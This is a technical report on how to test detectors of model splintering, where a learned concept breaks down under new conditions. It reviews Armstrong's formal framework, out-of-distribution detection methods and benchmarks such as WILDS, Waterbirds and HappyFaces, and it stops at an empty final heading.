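# Testing detectors of concept breakdown (model splintering) when the relevant shifts are unknown in advance

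## What is a splintering detector, and why is it hard to test?

Model splintering is the breakdown of a concept or goal when the situation around it changes. A concept such as "death" or "happiness" usually stands for several features that occur together, so nobody has to decide which of them define it. When some of these features occur without the others, several ways of extending the concept fit all the old cases equally well but give different answers in the new ones. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term in 2020. He was thinking of machine-learning systems that learn human preferences from examples.

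*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates model splintering with the concept of death. People could once equate death with the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Most people now define death as brain death, and a technology for repairing brains would force another revision.

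A splintering detector is any procedure that flags inputs or situations in which a learned concept may have broken down in this way. Armstrong proposes that a system should respond to such a flag by becoming cautious or asking people what they meant. Detectors are hard to test because somebody has to think of cases of breakdown before collecting them and running the detector on them, and the detector is meant mainly for cases that nobody thought of.

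### Armstrong's formal picture

Armstrong describes a model as a set of three things, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, such as temperature or colour. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution that relates the features, so that some facts about an environment can be used to predict others. In the ideal gas model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are ordinary conditions, and Q encodes the gas law.

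A refinement M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} covers at least the same environments as the original model and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume that a given quantity of molecules occupies. One litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure is a single environment in the old model, but the new model has separate environments for a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. A map q takes each new environment to the corresponding old one by dropping the extra feature.

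Now add a reward function R, a rule that assigns a value to each environment of the old model. A version R′ for the new model has to satisfy

R′(e′) = R(q(e′))

for every new environment e′ that has an old counterpart. Armstrong calls any such R′ a refactoring of R. The condition places no limit on R′ in environments without an old counterpart, so many different rules usually satisfy it. He therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which are roughly the simple ones. The refinement splinters the reward when it leaves no single natural refactoring, typically because two or more natural candidates disagree.

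His running example, borrowed from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has two kinds of object. Rubes are red cubes with a smooth surface that do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are blue eggs with a furred surface that do. Suppose a system earns one point for every red object. In training, counting smooth objects would have earned exactly the same points, and so would counting cubes or dark objects. The same goes for any weighted sum

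R′ = α·(red) + β·(smooth) + γ·(cube) + δ·(dark), with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

since a rube has all four features and a blegg has none. The weights can even be perverse. Armstrong gives a rule with weight 1 on cube, one half each on smooth and dark, and minus 1 on red. It gets the colour backwards and still matches the human's labels on every training object.

Nothing has splintered so far, because all the candidate rules agree on every existing object. They disagree once a red, dark, furred cube appears. Counting red objects gives it one point, counting smooth objects gives it none, and the perverse rule gives it half a point.

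The definition needs the word "natural". Without it, "count every red object except that one over there" would be a legitimate candidate, and one more ordinary rube would be enough to splinter the reward. Armstrong accepts that both "simple" and "disagree" need a tolerance, and suggests speaking of degrees of splintering. Any detector built on the definition therefore depends on someone's choice of tolerance. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan raised the example of the Bitcoin blockchain. It is longer almost every day than it has ever been, so almost every day is technically new territory, and a detector that fired at every novelty would fire constantly. Armstrong agreed that splintering is "constantly happening" and fell back on human judgement to sort the features that matter from those that do not.

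### The hidden metal

Armstrong's more important case for testing involves a feature that nobody was tracking. The system later learns that the objects contain metal. In the training set, every rube contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium, but in the wider world many rubes contain vanadium and many bleggs contain palladium. There are now two natural ways to extend the old reward for rubes, based on either the object's exterior or the metal inside it.

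| Object | Points for red | Points for smooth | Points for palladium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube from training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg from training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red furred cube with palladium | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary-looking rube with vanadium | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Armstrong concludes from this that looking for splintering relative to the training environment is a way to detect that a system has left that environment, even when the change is in features that neither the human nor the AI detected at first. A test of a splintering detector would have to check this claim.

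This claim is weaker than it may sound. In the example, the system learns about the metals before anything raises a flag, and it must also be able to work out that metal correlated with colour in the training set. A system with only a camera receives the same image from a palladium rube and a vanadium rube, and no score computed from that image can separate them. The claim therefore covers features that went unnoticed in training only if the system picks them up later.

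The phrase "from the training environment" matters too, because Armstrong shows that a chain of natural steps need not add up to a natural step. For example, a system might have colour as its only feature and a reward for red objects. Moving it from the training set into the wider world leaves "count red" as the one natural reading of the reward, and adding shape as a feature afterwards doesn't change that. But going directly from the training set to the final model makes "count red" and "count cubes" equally natural, because colour and shape always went together in training. A detector that compares each update only with the previous one could therefore miss the break.

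### How detectors work

Most existing detectors come from a neighbouring field, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to flag inputs that do not come from the training distribution. The oldest approach uses the model's own uncertainty. A classifier produces a number for each class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest detector flags an input when the highest probability is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this measures doubt about which known label to assign, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A photograph with several objects in it can produce high uncertainty even when it is typical of the training data, and a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. Across 14 image models,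 detectors of this type wrongly accepted on average more than 60% of the OOD images when set to accept 95% of the in-distribution ones. Confident errors are the more worrying problem for splintering, because nothing about a red furred cube would make a classifier that relies on colour alone less confident.

Other detectors measure distance from the training data. They usually work on the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes just before its final classification step. The Mahalanobis method fits a cloud of points to each training class and computes

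(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the feature vector of the new input, μ the centre of a class and Σ the covariance of the features, which rescales distances by how much the data normally vary in each direction. The smallest value over all classes is the distance, and a large distance raises the flag. The weakness is that a network has little incentive to compute features it does not need for its task. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs. A random dog came out as more suspicious than a random picture from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, because the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. Distance can mislead in the other direction as well: a rube under unfamiliar lighting may lie far from the training data and still be a rube beyond dispute.

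Detectors based on disagreement come closest to Armstrong's definition. They train several classifiers that all fit the training labels, push them to differ elsewhere, and treat disagreement on a new input as a warning. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed an early version, which learns several such classifiers and then picks one using a few labels from the new setting. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address what they call complete spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in training but not in general. It is complete when no training example is an exception to it, as with colour and shape among the rubes. Their method, ACE, trains every classifier on the labelled data and also uses unlabelled data from the new setting. At each round,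 it trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled inputs where they are already most likely to disagree, and leaves the rest alone. The user sets a lower bound on the share of inputs where the rival concepts should disagree. ACE is mainly meant to produce good candidate concepts, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues also suggest using the whole set to calibrate uncertainty, which would allow it to flag doubtful inputs.

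The features this method separates depend largely on the unlabelled data. On AXRP, Armstrong described images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People notice two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the images contain hundreds, because any curve of any digit is enough to tell the classes apart. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful split is between the top and bottom digits, but digits with swapped halves would call for a different split. Similarly, if metal and colour still go together in a batch of unlabelled objects, those objects give the method no basis for separating the two. Daniels and colleagues also note that the classifiers may learn to disagree over something unrelated to the concept. Armstrong thinks choosing among the candidate extensions is easier than getting the right one onto the list, which he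 sees as one of the bigger challenges.

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he also sketches a disagreement detector for systems that act. In his example, an AI talks to people who then click "happy" or "disappointed", and the click sets the reward. The AI later notices that people who click "happy" nearly always smile. Clicks and smiles are now two candidate rewards, but the reward itself has not splintered while maximising one maximises the other. It splinters when the AI meets smiling people who leave before the survey, or bored ones who click at random. Armstrong's measure weights each candidate reward by its simplicity and its fit to the labelled data. It then compares the best results the AI could get by pursuing each candidate separately with the best it could get by pursuing the weighted mix. As an invented example, if the AI could score 1 on clicks alone or 1 on smiles alone,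 but no course of action averages more than 0.6 across both, the gap is 0.4. The system registers significant splintering when the gap passes a set threshold. An advantage of this measure is that it ignores disagreements that don't affect what the AI can achieve, but it still depends on which candidate rewards are on the list.

### Types of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The OOD literature mostly works with two types, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines in the usual way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that labels them stays the same, as with blurred photographs or cartoon versions of familiar animals. Under semantic shift, new classes or concepts appear, like the aeroplane among the cats and dogs. Each type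 contains many shift families, which are groups of shifts with a common cause, such as blur or noise. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses that the risks and remedies differ between families even within one type.

Splintering does not fit this scheme very well. A red furred cube need not belong to a new class, but we also can't say that the labelling rule has stayed the same, because the training labels never fixed a rule that covers it. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" to mean the arrival of new classes, which is only one of the ways a concept can break down. For a system that serves people, it matters more whether a shift is value-relevant, meaning that it changes, or leaves unsettled, what the system should do according to the values it was meant to serve. New lighting in the factory usually isn't value-relevant, but a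 change of metal is if the owner wanted the rubes for their metal.

For testing, it also matters whether people anticipated the shift. A known shift is one that test designers chose in advance, whether they found it in real data or built it. If they built it, it is called a planted shift, as in HappyFaces, a set of face images with the word "happy" or "sad" printed on them. An unanticipated shift is one that neither the detector's builders nor its testers had in mind. It can be of any type and may look trivial in hindsight. Once somebody adds it to a test, it becomes a known shift for all later detectors.

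### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

Nearly every detector gives each input a score. In this report, a higher score means the input is more suspicious. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold. Flagging an ordinary input is a false alarm, and failing to flag a shifted input is a miss. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

The field mainly uses two summary numbers, and recent work such as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports both. The first is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes it as the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose three ordinary inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two shifted ones score 3 and 5. The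 shifted input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less so for running one, because that requires choosing a threshold.

The second number, FPR95, does fix a threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of shifted inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. The name, "false positive rate at 95%", confuses newcomers because "positive" here means "accepted as ordinary". If rejecting an input counts as raising an alarm, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of shifted inputs and report the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects, so their figures are not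 comparable with those defined as above.

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate may also produce mostly false alarms when few objects are in doubt. If 10 objects in 10,000 are in doubt, a detector that catches nearly all of them will flag about 500 ordinary ones along with them, so only about one flag in fifty will be correct.

### One detector, two results

Suppose a factory installs a detector for its rube sorter and sets the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate (all numbers here are invented). A tester who has thought about colour and shape prepares 50 objects in which the two conflict, such as blue cubes and red eggs. The detector flags 48 of them, so the tester reports a detection rate of 96%, or an FPR95 of 4%.

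Another tester happens to know about the metal and prepares 50 objects that look like ordinary rubes but contain vanadium. The same detector, at the same threshold, flags 3 of them, for a detection rate of 6% and an FPR95 of 94%. Flagging 5% of objects at random would do about as well, catching two or three of the 50.

The detector was the same in both tests. Pooling the results does not help much either, because the combined detection rate depends on the mixture of cases the tester chose. It is 51% with equal numbers of colour conflicts and metal changes, and 87% with nine colour conflicts for every metal change. If nobody in the factory has heard of vanadium, the tester runs only the first test, and everyone quotes its 96% detection rate.

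There are two reasons to doubt the 96% score. The first is that the detector may have flagged the right objects because of something other than the conflict between their colour and shape. For example, the 50 conflicting objects might have come from a different supplier and had a slightly different sheen, and the detector might have responded to the sheen. The tester can check this with better controls, such as adding normal rubes from the new supplier to see whether the detector flags those too.

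The other doubt is whether the result carries over to shifts outside the test. This depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict performance in the situations it is meant to represent. Even if the controls reveal no problems and the detector does respond to conflicts between colour and shape, its owner still won't know how it will do on metal or on later shifts, and running it on another 50 blue cubes would not help.

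## What do WILDS and similar benchmarks measure?

Most collections of known shifts come from research on robustness, which studies how well a model keeps its accuracy when the data change. The two main ones are WILDS and DomainBed, a set of image datasets. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brought together ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications, because many benchmarks of the time relied on artificial changes such as recoloured digits. WILDS is a natural starting point for testing a splintering detector on realistic data, but it scores the model, not the detector.

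### How WILDS works

Every example in WILDS has an input, a correct label and a domain, which is the source of the example, such as a hospital or a camera. Koh and colleagues treat the training and test data as two mixtures of domains,

P = Σ q_d · P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of examples from domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the mixture. A shift is a change in the shares. In some datasets the test domains have a share of zero in training, as when a tumour classifier goes to a new hospital. In others the model has seen every domain, and its score is its accuracy on the domain where it does worst. The satellite images combine the two: training uses images from before 2013, the test uses images from 2016 onwards, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region.

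Models trained in the standard way did worse after the shift on all ten datasets. The datasets use different measures, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
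| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict properties of molecules | Molecular scaffold | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Spot toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | Country | 0.60 | 0.45 |
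| Amazon | Predict star ratings | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model can score low in a new setting for reasons other than the shift. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included the test domains and compared the two models on the same test images. The wheat scores come from such a comparison, but the Camelyon17 gap could partly reflect a harder test hospital, because the 93.2% was measured on held-out images from the training hospitals.

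Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift came with a large drop in performance, the task was realistic, and the training data varied enough for a model to have some chance of learning to cope. These rules excluded several real shifts. On BDD100K, a set of driving images, they found no substantial drop across changes of weather, time and place. Many shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops. In data on police stops in New York, accuracy differed widely between racial groups, but training models specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy didn't help, so the shift did not cause the differences.

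Including only datasets whose shifts hurt performance makes sense for a robustness benchmark, but it means WILDS can't test whether a detector leaves harmless shifts unflagged, as a good detector must. A detector that flags every change of source would look excellent on WILDS. The rejected datasets, whose shifts did little harm, would be useful controls.

WILDS also leaves out the central case of splintering, because measuring a drop in accuracy requires a correct label for every test example. When a concept has broken down, people may disagree on the label or not have decided on one yet.

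All ten shifts are real, but they were known in advance. Someone had to record which hospital or camera each example came from, then decide which hospitals or cameras to keep out of training.

### A detector test on Camelyon17

The Camelyon17 dataset in WILDS contains about 456,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled for whether it contains tumour. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. WILDS uses three hospitals for training, one for choosing a model's settings, and one for the final test.

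The tester trains a tumour classifier on patches from the three hospitals and attaches the detector to it. The tester then uses other patches from the same hospitals to set the detector's threshold, say at a 5% false-alarm rate. The tester can adjust the detector using the fourth hospital, and then runs it once on the fifth.

The tester then has to decide which patches the detector should flag. Suppose the fifth hospital supplies 1,000 patches and the classifier, at 70.3% accuracy, gets 703 right and 297 wrong. One hypothetical detector reacts to the new stain and flags 900 patches, about 90% of the right answers and about 90% of the wrong ones. Another flags 200 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones.

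| Share flagged | Stain detector | Error detector |
|---|---|---|
| All patches from the new hospital | 90% | 30% |
| Patches the classifier gets wrong | 90% | 67% |
| Patches the classifier gets right | 90% | 14% |

If the aim is OOD detection, the detector should flag every patch from the new hospital, and the stain detector easily scores best. If the aim is to flag inputs the classifier gets wrong, which researchers call out-of-model-scope detection, the stain detector is useless because its flags carry no information about errors. WILDS has the labels for both tests but doesn't specify which to run. It has no labels for a third test, in which the detector should flag patches whose label depends on which reasonable reading of "tumour" is used. Pathologists would have to create those labels by going through the slides and marking the doubtful cases.

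The large number of patches can also make a detection rate look more precise than it is. With tens of thousands of patches, the sampling error is tiny, but all of them come from one hospital, so the test contains only one example of a change of hospital. Koh and colleagues warn developers against overfitting to it. Even with the hospital fixed, the classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so two detectors' scores are comparable only if both monitor the same trained classifier.

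Some researchers have built related tests on top of robustness datasets. *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for comparing methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. These methods estimate accuracy across a whole dataset, whereas a splintering detector has to flag individual inputs or situations.

### Waterbirds and HappyFaces

Benchmarks with planted shifts give the tester more control. In Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The usual score is the model's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The tester knows what has changed, and could show a detector the same bird against two backgrounds to see what the detector responds to. Koh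 and colleagues value isolated shifts for this reason, but warn that robustness to artificial shifts need not transfer to real ones.

HappyFaces is closer to the splintering problem. Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, built it to measure whether an algorithm can find more than one way to extend a concept. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". The labels therefore fit both recognising expressions and reading words. Waterbirds, by contrast, has a few training images that break the link between bird and background.

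The algorithm also receives unlabelled images, which can include all four combinations of face and word. It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. Aligned AI then tests them on images split equally among the four combinations. Images in which face and word conflict are called "cross type", and their share of the unlabelled set is the mix rate. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the algorithm has fewer conflicting images to learn from.

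Aligned AI defined two scores. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right. The other, which it calls the AUC, is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. This AUC is the area under a curve of accuracy against mix rate, not the AUROC.

Aligned AI published the benchmark with results for its own method, "extrapolate", and for the method of Lee et al., which works best at a mix rate of around 50%. The best results were a performance of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an AUC of 0.903. These results are weaker than they look, because an algorithm can reach 0.75 by mostly random behaviour. For example, two classifiers that both read the word would score 100% on words and 50% on expressions, which averages to 75%. A performance of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

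HappyFaces doesn't score a detector either, but it would be easy to make one by flagging every image on which the two classifiers disagree. Suppose each classifier is right 92.5% of the time, whatever the image, and their errors are independent. On a cross-type image they should disagree, and they do so when both are right or both are wrong:

0.925² + 0.075² ≈ 0.86.

On an ordinary image, the two classifiers disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.925 × 0.075 ≈ 0.14. Among 1,000 images with a 10% mix rate, the detector would flag 86 of the 100 conflicts and about 125 of the 900 ordinary images. Only about 41% of its flags would be correct, even though both classifiers exceed the 90% threshold. Classifiers with good HappyFaces scores can therefore make a poor detector, though these figures are rough because real errors may well not be independent.

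In a comment on the announcement, AI safety researcher Koen Holtman objected that HappyFaces looked more like a clustering problem, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups, than a distribution shift problem. He sketched a simple solution that sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters, then uses the labelled images to identify the two clusters that already have labels. The two ways of assigning "happy" and "sad" to the remaining clusters give the two classifiers. Holtman didn't expect this method to win, since the clustering step ignores useful information in the labelled images. He added that if clustering did badly, this might be a sign that preparing for every possible split takes more than two classifiers.

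Aligned AI concedes part of this in its description of the benchmark. It calls HappyFaces a simplified version of the problem, in which the algorithm retrains once on all the unlabelled images, and says the eventual aim is to detect the ambiguity from a single image. Holtman's objection seems right about unanticipated shifts, because the algorithm receives examples of the shift before it has to respond, and its designers know that there are two features to find. Still, unlike WILDS, HappyFaces tests whether an algorithm can recover two readings of a concept when the labels favour neither.

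Another commenter suggested removing the exceptions from Waterbirds, which would make the link between bird and background perfect and give an equally hard but more natural dataset. But the algorithm's designers would still know which two features to look for.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Datasets that measure one general ability should rank methods in roughly the same order, but Waterbirds and similar datasets don't always do so. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tested whether such benchmarks agree on 22 training methods that aim to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. In scores already published by other researchers, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a large image benchmark. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The spread of scores was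 similar on both, so the disagreement wasn't caused by one benchmark having become too easy.

Bell and colleagues then ran the methods themselves on eight existing benchmarks and proposed three criteria for a valid one. The first, ERM failure, requires that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training to minimise average error, produce a model that does clearly worse on some groups than on others. The second, discriminative power, requires that different methods get different scores. Under the third, convergent validity, a benchmark should agree with benchmarks that measure something similar and disagree with those that don't.

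To apply the third criterion, they needed a measure of what each benchmark tests. They used

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ],

where X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst group. M_ERM is an ordinarily trained model, and M_RW is the same model with extra weight on rare groups in training, which discourages it from using the spurious correlation. A large K means that the second model explains the worst group much better, so the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ a K of −0.47. The two benchmarks apparently disagree because they test different things, although researchers had been using both to choose between the same methods.

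ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, failed all three criteria. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained model varied by only 0.65 points between groups, so a better method had hardly any failure to fix. MultiNLI, a language dataset, met the first two criteria but not the third. Waterbirds tied for best on convergent validity with Citybirds, a version of it that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds.

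The same criteria carry over to detector tests with some changes:

- **Failure.** The shift has to break the monitored system, or at least leave its concept ambiguous. Otherwise the detector may be right to stay silent, and the test will count its silence as a miss.
- **Discriminative power.** The test has to separate good detectors from trivial ones. On Camelyon17, a tester could include a "detector" that only measures the average colour of a patch. If it matches the serious entries, the test is mostly measuring stain.
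- **Convergent validity.** Tests of similar breakdowns should rank detectors similarly. Bell and colleagues ranked training methods, so whether detector rankings transfer between shifts needs separate evidence.

Convergent validity is the hardest to establish for unanticipated shifts, because calculating K requires a label for each example's group, and nobody can choose those groups without knowing which feature might mislead the model. Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate K for their own data and pick the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, accuracy rose from 58.65% to 59.25%.

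### Accuracy on the line

Even a benchmark with a large drop in accuracy may not show whether a model relies on the wrong feature. Models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data, and when researchers plot the two accuracies for many models, the points often lie close to a rising line. Miller and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 as "accuracy on the line". To get a straight line, they transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

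Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If the better models owed their accuracy to misleading features, they should do worse once those features stopped predicting the label. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the pattern to the benchmarks, which don't contain the shifts that would expose a model's reliance on such features.

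For example, suppose one model classifies by shape and is right 75% of the time everywhere, while another classifies by colour and is right 90% of the time in training. If colour matches the label for only 80% of the test examples, this shift lowers the colour model's accuracy by ten points, but it still beats the shape model. The ranking reverses only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time. If the match falls to 10%, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model still scores 75%.

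An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states such a condition, that a dataset is a reliable test when the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new setting. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) gives an example from ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. Baseline methods kept high accuracy in the two domains where colour and label were correlated in the same direction, but did badly in the domain where the correlation was reversed.

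Salaudeen and colleagues show that if a benchmark meets their conditions, accuracy on familiar data should not correlate strongly and positively with accuracy on shifted data. In most leading benchmarks it does, so they are "misspecified" as tests of reliance on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, lists DomainBed and WILDS as the two suites whose datasets the team checked. It describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If most patients with collapsed lungs at the test hospital also have tubes, the model will pass, even though it would miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

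Accuracy on the line can occur alongside the drops in WILDS. If one model falls from 90% to 70% and another from 80% to 60%, both lose 20 points and their order stays the same. Koh and colleagues selected datasets where accuracy drops, while Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the order of the models changes. A benchmark without accuracy on the line could still be a poor test for other reasons.

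A misspecified benchmark can reward the wrong behaviour in detectors. For example, a detector might correctly identify that the lung model relies on tubes and flag every patient without one. At a hospital where tubes remain a good guide, few patients with collapsed lungs lack a tube, and the model is right about most healthy patients without one. A test that counts flags on correct answers as false alarms would score this detector lower than one that never detected the problem.

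### Failures inside the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that many of these benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, but that averaging hides them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for the subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data. A search through a large enough pool might find an unusual subset by chance, so they used separate groups of models to find the subset and test it.

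The search found subsets on which better models did worse. The table gives the largest for which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
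| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different art styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, which is three-quarters of the data. The negative trend can disappear in the total because the total depends on how much accuracy varies between models on each part. A strong positive trend on the remaining quarter can outweigh a weaker negative one on the subset.

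Salaudeen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting hard or badly labelled cases. The result also held, though less strongly, when the models used for the test had different architectures from those used for the search. In the wildlife photos, the chosen examples included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight.

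They also picked the shifted images that lay farthest from the training images according to CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers. This didn't recover the harmful subsets, and the correlation on the chosen images was often positive. A detector that measures distance in a similar way could therefore flag the most unusual images and still miss those on which the better models make errors.

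The subsets are hard to interpret, however. The X-ray data came with patient records, which showed that one category of pleural conditions was modestly more common in the subset than in the full set (68% against 61%). Most of the datasets have no such records. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, the answers were inconsistent. Among zero-shot vision-language models, which had no specific training on these datasets, those that did better on the familiar data mostly did better on the subsets too. Salaudeen and colleagues don't treat this as proof of robustness, because both sets may have been new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

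Some researchers would also say that a correlation that helps on average is not spurious. That may be reasonable if the goal is average accuracy, but less so for a system that has to serve each patient. A detector is meant to find the cases where a generally useful rule fails, so a detector test on hospital 5 should report results on the 60,000 patches in the harmful subset as well as on the whole hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets, so testers would not have to train thousands of models again.

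### The case for known shifts

Common benchmarks are still useful for comparing methods. Before DomainBed, researchers tested their methods on different datasets, models and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell which improvements were real. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used DomainBed to run nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that most of the earlier gains had come from inconsistent evaluation. Similarly, three methods designed for distribution shifts generally did no better than ordinary training on WILDS, except on its CivilComments dataset.

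A detector attached to a stronger model may score higher because of the model. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the same doubt about recent progress in robustness. Comparing detectors on a shared dataset with a fixed model would remove this source of confusion, even if all the shifts in the dataset are familiar.

Studying planted shifts can also help us understand real ones. Koh and colleagues cite a finding that training on artificially blurred images improved performance on photographs with real blur. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) controlled the training data to study how spurious correlations affect detection, and explained theoretically why a model's reliance on features of the environment leads to high detection error. The effect of spurious correlations would be hard to establish with data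 from a new hospital, where many things change at once.

Failure on an easy known shift is often more informative than success. As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of all detectors would work on unanticipated shifts, and that 95% of those pass a given benchmark, along with 70% of the others. A pass then raises the chance that a detector would work on unanticipated shifts from 50% to only 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. This assumes that detectors that would work nearly always pass, which is plausible if the benchmark contains an obvious breakdown such as a blue cube in the rube sorter, but less so if detectors lose marks for ignoring a harmless change of stain.

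## Do detectors that succeed on one known shift succeed on the next?

Researchers can't test a detector on a shift that nobody has thought of, but they can tune it on one known shift and test it on another. If scores on known shifts don't predict one another, they are unlikely to predict performance on unanticipated shifts. Several groups have tried this, mostly on image classifiers. Detectors often lose much of their accuracy on the second shift, and the best detector for one shift may be a poor choice for the next.

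### Adding a third dataset

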